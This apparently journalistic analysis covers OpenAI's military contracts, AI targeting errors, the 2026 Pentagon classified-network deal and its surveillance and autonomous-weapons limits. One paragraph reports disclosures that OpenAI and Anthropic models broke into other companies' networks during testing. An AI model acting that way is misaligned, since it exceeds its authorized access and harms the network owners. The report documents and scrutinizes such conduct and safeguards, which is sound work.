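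Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that it may be necessary to separate military AI completely from commercial models and to keep personal data out of commercial training sets. They acknowledged that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could leak data through its answers. Separation would therefore help prevent tampering but do little to protect civilians whom the model misidentifies.

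### How errors build up

The bias and hallucinations (invented statements presented as fact) that Khlaaf had warned about in January 2024 affect targeting differently. A biased model might repeatedly treat one dialect or neighborhood as suspicious, while a hallucinating one might add a meeting that never took place to an intelligence summary. An analyst might notice the bias over time, but would catch the invented meeting only by checking the original material.

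In July 2026 AI Now and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm in war, showed how such faults might combine. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is an interactive story that follows an invented strike through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. It simplifies the process and does not copy any one country's procedure, but its creators say advanced militaries already use the technology it depicts, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

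In the story, a phone enters a monitored area and sends a text in a regional dialect. Software translates part of it as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure. The analyst doubts the translation, but the duty translator is unavailable. Another program matches the phone to a man called Christo and rates the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy at seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review Christo's social media posts, contacts and movements, skips some of the evidence, and confirms the rating. A drone's software then uses size and gait to label the people loading trucks nearby as men of military age.

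Each result makes the next look more convincing. If four steps were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only 66 percent of the time. A careful reviewer can stop an error from carrying through to the next step, but the time limit encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it.

Because the strike is fictional, it can illustrate a type of failure but not show how often militaries fail this way. In her Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf put the accuracy of such systems at "30 to 60%", which she considered close to indiscriminate targeting. She did not say which systems or tasks she meant, and her figure implies a far higher error rate than Abraham's sources reported for Lavender. Models have also improved greatly since 2024. Her point that they do worst in situations unlike their training data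 is more useful, since an enemy has a strong incentive to create such situations.

### Whether AI can make strikes more accurate

Defenders of AI targeting systems expect them to reduce the mistakes people make without AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast that AI lets leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions, and that humans always decide what to shoot. An Israeli soldier quoted in the London Review of Books had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and said the machine "did it coldly". Software does not get tired or want revenge. If it shortened the search for a target, officers could spend the time saved checking who else was in the building.

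RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from a British defense think tank, accepts that AI could refine targeting. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel played a limited role, but the reports on Lavender challenged that view. The commentary concludes that Israel seems to have used its tools more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot verify the reports without access to the systems. Its defense of the technology is the most persuasive one because it treats better targeting as something a military must choose to pursue. The officers' accounts suggest that Israel used the time it saved to attack more targets.

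Research on US strikes offers little support for the claim that AI has reduced harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Project Maven, a Pentagon program that detects people and vehicles in images and video, had made targeting more accurate. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the men inside died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

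*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports a similar lack of evidence from early use of military AI in Somalia. A rise in civilian deaths does not prove that AI caused it, since a military may also strike more often or loosen its rules. A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without AI, along with the error rates of human analysts. In March 2026, however, a US military spokesperson told Airwars that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. Airwars had asked about a 2024 attack in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A US official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting.

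## OpenAI's defense contracts after the change

On September 30, 2024, less than nine months after OpenAI deleted the military clause, US Africa Command explained in a procurement document why it wanted to buy cloud services from Microsoft without considering other sellers. The command oversees US military operations in Africa, including drone strikes in Somalia. It named "OpenAI tools" among the features that made Microsoft's cloud essential to its mission. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) revealed the document.

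The command wanted help analyzing "vast amounts of data" and warned that it would make slower decisions without it, but gave little detail about the tasks. It had to justify skipping a competition, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its need for these particular tools. The purchase cost less than $15 million, but that covers Microsoft's cloud services as a whole, so OpenAI's share is unknown. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft.

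Khlaaf, who had joined AI Now by then, called the plan "extremely alarming" because such tools "consistently fabricate outputs". Africa Command had already made grave errors without these tools. It announced that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia had killed five terrorists and no civilians, but a secret military investigation found that at least three civilians had died, including a woman and her four-year-old daughter. This could suggest that the command needed better help with its data, or that it was poorly placed to catch a tool's mistakes.

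OpenAI published its approach to national security work on October 24, the day before The Intercept's article. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) had described the company's search for defense customers a week earlier. OpenAI said that democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability guided its national security work. Its examples, none of which involved combat, included the DARPA project, the US Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to reduce paperwork, and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

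Six weeks later OpenAI partnered with Anduril. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, and to combine the models with Anduril's military hardware and software. The aim was to "detect, assess and respond to" airborne threats in real time. Both companies were suppliers, and their announcement named no government purchase.

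Counter-drone work is probably the easiest kind of weapons work to reconcile with a rule against harming people, because shooting down a drone kills no pilot. But the press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), also described threats from "legacy manned platforms", and responding to one of those could kill a crew. The companies said they would focus on countering unmanned aircraft, so the phrase may have been background rather than a plan.

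### The $200 million prototype contract

The Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI its first large direct contract in June 2025, to build prototypes. The Intercept dates the signed paperwork to July. OpenAI gave peaceful examples of the work, such as helping service members get health care, simplifying the use of purchasing data, and cyber defense. The department described the purpose more broadly, as addressing problems "in both warfighting and enterprise" work.

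Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the contract was worth up to $200 million, but that the department committed just under $2 million at the time of the award. HigherGov, a procurement database, lists a later one-year extension, to June 2027, which raised the listed value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The $200 million ceiling is therefore a poor measure of how much work OpenAI did.

US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, gave OpenAI a smaller contract but committed more money, hiring the company for $3.5 million to provide "AI platform training". Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* attributes the lack of attention partly to the type of contract. The Defense Department often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal procurement rules and do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site.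 There may be other contracts that no journalist has found.

OpenAI promised in 2025 that every use under the prototype contract would follow its usage policies. Eight months later, it accepted different baseline terms for classified work.

### How the February 2026 agreement works

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had just refused a similar deal because it could not get contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Altman announced the agreement hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

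The contract excerpts that OpenAI published the next day let the department use its technology "for all lawful purposes". A usage policy forbids things that the law may allow. Here the law sets the default, and anything OpenAI wants to prevent needs an exception or a technical barrier. OpenAI says the agreement protects three red lines, which it states more strongly than the contract does:

| OpenAI's red line | Contract text |
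|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information; from March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No such decisions where the same authorities require a human to approve them |

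OpenAI relies on more than this text. The model runs in the cloud, since the agreement does not allow copies on "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs a "safety stack" around the model, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), which can flag forbidden requests. The company may update the classifiers and does not have to supply a model without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though the company does not explain when they would review a request. If the department breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

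OpenAI argues that this approach protects better than relying on a usage policy, and it claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The first claim is plausible, because a classifier can catch a request as it arrives. But a classifier works on text, which may not show whether the messages belong to Americans or how the department got them.

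Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle to drones that must choose targets while an enemy jams their radios, because they need a model on board. OpenAI says that any fully autonomous weapon would need one. But a drone with a working connection could take instructions from a cloud model, and a model could choose targets before launch. The limit also applies only to this agreement, so it would not stop a contractor from installing one of OpenAI's open-weight models on a drone.

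### Objections to the terms

The red line on autonomous weapons is absolute, but the contract clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The department writes many of those rules itself, and the clause does not prohibit a weapon from selecting targets without a person where department policy allows it. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reported that critics questioned whether the limits hold under existing law and policy.

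OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department cannot loosen the limits by changing its rules. The published excerpts only partly support this. They give a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but none for the general phrase about law, regulation and policy. Even holding the department to the 2023 directive may not help much, because the passage OpenAI cites requires autonomous systems to be tested before deployment but does not forbid them.

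The surveillance terms changed within days. After a backlash, Altman approached the department about stronger language. The two sides agreed on it but had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the change. The March 2 additions bar the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance and from "deliberate" tracking of US persons, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

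In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) explains why qualifiers such as "deliberate" matter. US agencies usually describe their collection of Americans' data as incidental to a search for foreigners. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of those users were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking.

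He also points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already has. Under that definition, an analyst could ask OpenAI's model to build profiles of Americans from a purchased database without it counting as surveillance. The clause's ban on the "use" of commercial data might prevent this, but the published terms do not define "tracking" or "monitoring," so a reader cannot tell which interpretation the parties adopted.

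Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded intelligence agencies, because that would keep OpenAI's tools from analysts working on the war against Iran. The Intercept disclosed that he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. Laperruque considered the exclusion meaningful but asked whether other units could run tasks for the agencies. The exclusion would also leave OpenAI free to work with Cyber Command, which is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, although Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, once led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

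Publishing the contract would have answered many of these questions. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a user on X that she was not "obligated to share contract language". She had also said that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze commercially available data at scale, but a declassified 2022 intelligence report describes the department doing so. Mistakes like this made the company's summaries harder to rely on.

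Caitlin Kalinowski, who managed a hardware team in OpenAI's robotics division, announced on March 7 that she had resigned over the deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation, according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). She called it a governance problem, saying OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails. Altman also described the deal as "definitely rushed".

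### What The Intercept's lawsuit produced

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract paperwork it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages cover the 2025 prototype deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. The government had heavily redacted many of the documents. At the time, The Intercept also had a separate copyright suit pending against OpenAI.

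Besides supplying software, the companies had agreed to receive briefings on military missions and threats, advise the department on its AI strategy, and take part in simulated crises with its staff. The department hoped this exchange would help refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, thought the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies claimed to have set, since they had agreed to work on autonomous systems before they spoke of firm red lines. However, the term "autonomous systems" is ambiguous and could also refer to vehicles such as supply trucks.

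Under an OpenAI amendment dated February 27, the company would embed its cleared engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system. They could work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in the field. OpenAI had presented its cleared personnel as a safeguard, but the unredacted text describes engineers helping the customer rather than checking on it. Any checking duties may be in the fully redacted "System Oversight" section. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the signed agreement does contain the three red lines.

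### The dispute over refusals

The disputed request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003. Such a request can have an innocent purpose, because a model trained for the public might refuse to tell an artillery officer the blast radius of a shell. But refusals are one of the safeguards that OpenAI says it kept, and the redactions around the phrase make it hard to tell how far the department wanted to reduce refusals.

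Evans told The Intercept that the department agreed to remove the phrase from the draft after OpenAI rejected it. The department also denied that the final contract included the phrase.

Some evidence supports the other side. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. In a separate document, signed on February 6, OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded version, P00003. The government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" in the release.

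The February signatures show that OpenAI accepted an amendment with that number, but not that it accepted this text, because negotiators can revise a draft without renumbering it. OpenAI's account is therefore possible, and the lawyer's first answer may have been a careless mistake. The complete signed version would show which text OpenAI accepted.

### Khlaaf's criticism of risk forecasting

The four companies also agreed to supply the department with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of what could go wrong with their own products. According to the contracts, the companies have a clear view of coming developments, and their forecasts could help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

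Khlaaf was referring to these forecasts when she spoke of a conflict of interest. A company may lose a sale if it reports a serious flaw in its model, but it gives the military a reason to buy more if it warns of an AI arms race. She said such forecasts tend to stress "self-beneficial skewed risks", including the arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She also questioned the companies' competence, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The AI Now Institute republished the passage on its site.

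Her objection is strong when a forecast is the only evidence the department has. It is weaker as a reason to exclude the companies altogether, since they know the most about their unreleased models and an outside assessor would need their cooperation. The break-ins she cited became known partly because the companies disclosed them. Independent testing could expose a self-serving forecast, but only if the testers had enough access to repeat the company's work.

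### Wider access since May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the department signed agreements for classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. The department said the agreements were for "lawful operational use" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). OpenAI had asked in February that its terms be available to every AI company, but it is not publicly known whether the others accepted the same exceptions. The agreements also weaken OpenAI's threat to end its contract, because the department could move the work to another supplier.

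OpenAI's military version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, announced in February, went live on August 31 on GenAI.mil, which already had 1.7 million users. These users can use it for sensitive but unclassified material, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and OpenAI does not train its models on their data. A person familiar with the uses at OpenAI said most military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting.

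OpenAI also has customers in NATO. On November 17, the company said in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was giving NATO's communications agency advanced cybersecurity models to protect the alliance's networks. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in a month. OpenAI offers this help through Daybreak, a program it describes as a service for "trusted defenders".

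Two weeks earlier, however, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that a NATO cyber center in Estonia was using Daybreak to train people in offensive operations. The exercise combines cyberattacks with conventional military action. Attacking a practice network harms nobody, and defenders can learn from it, but the same training prepares people to attack real networks.
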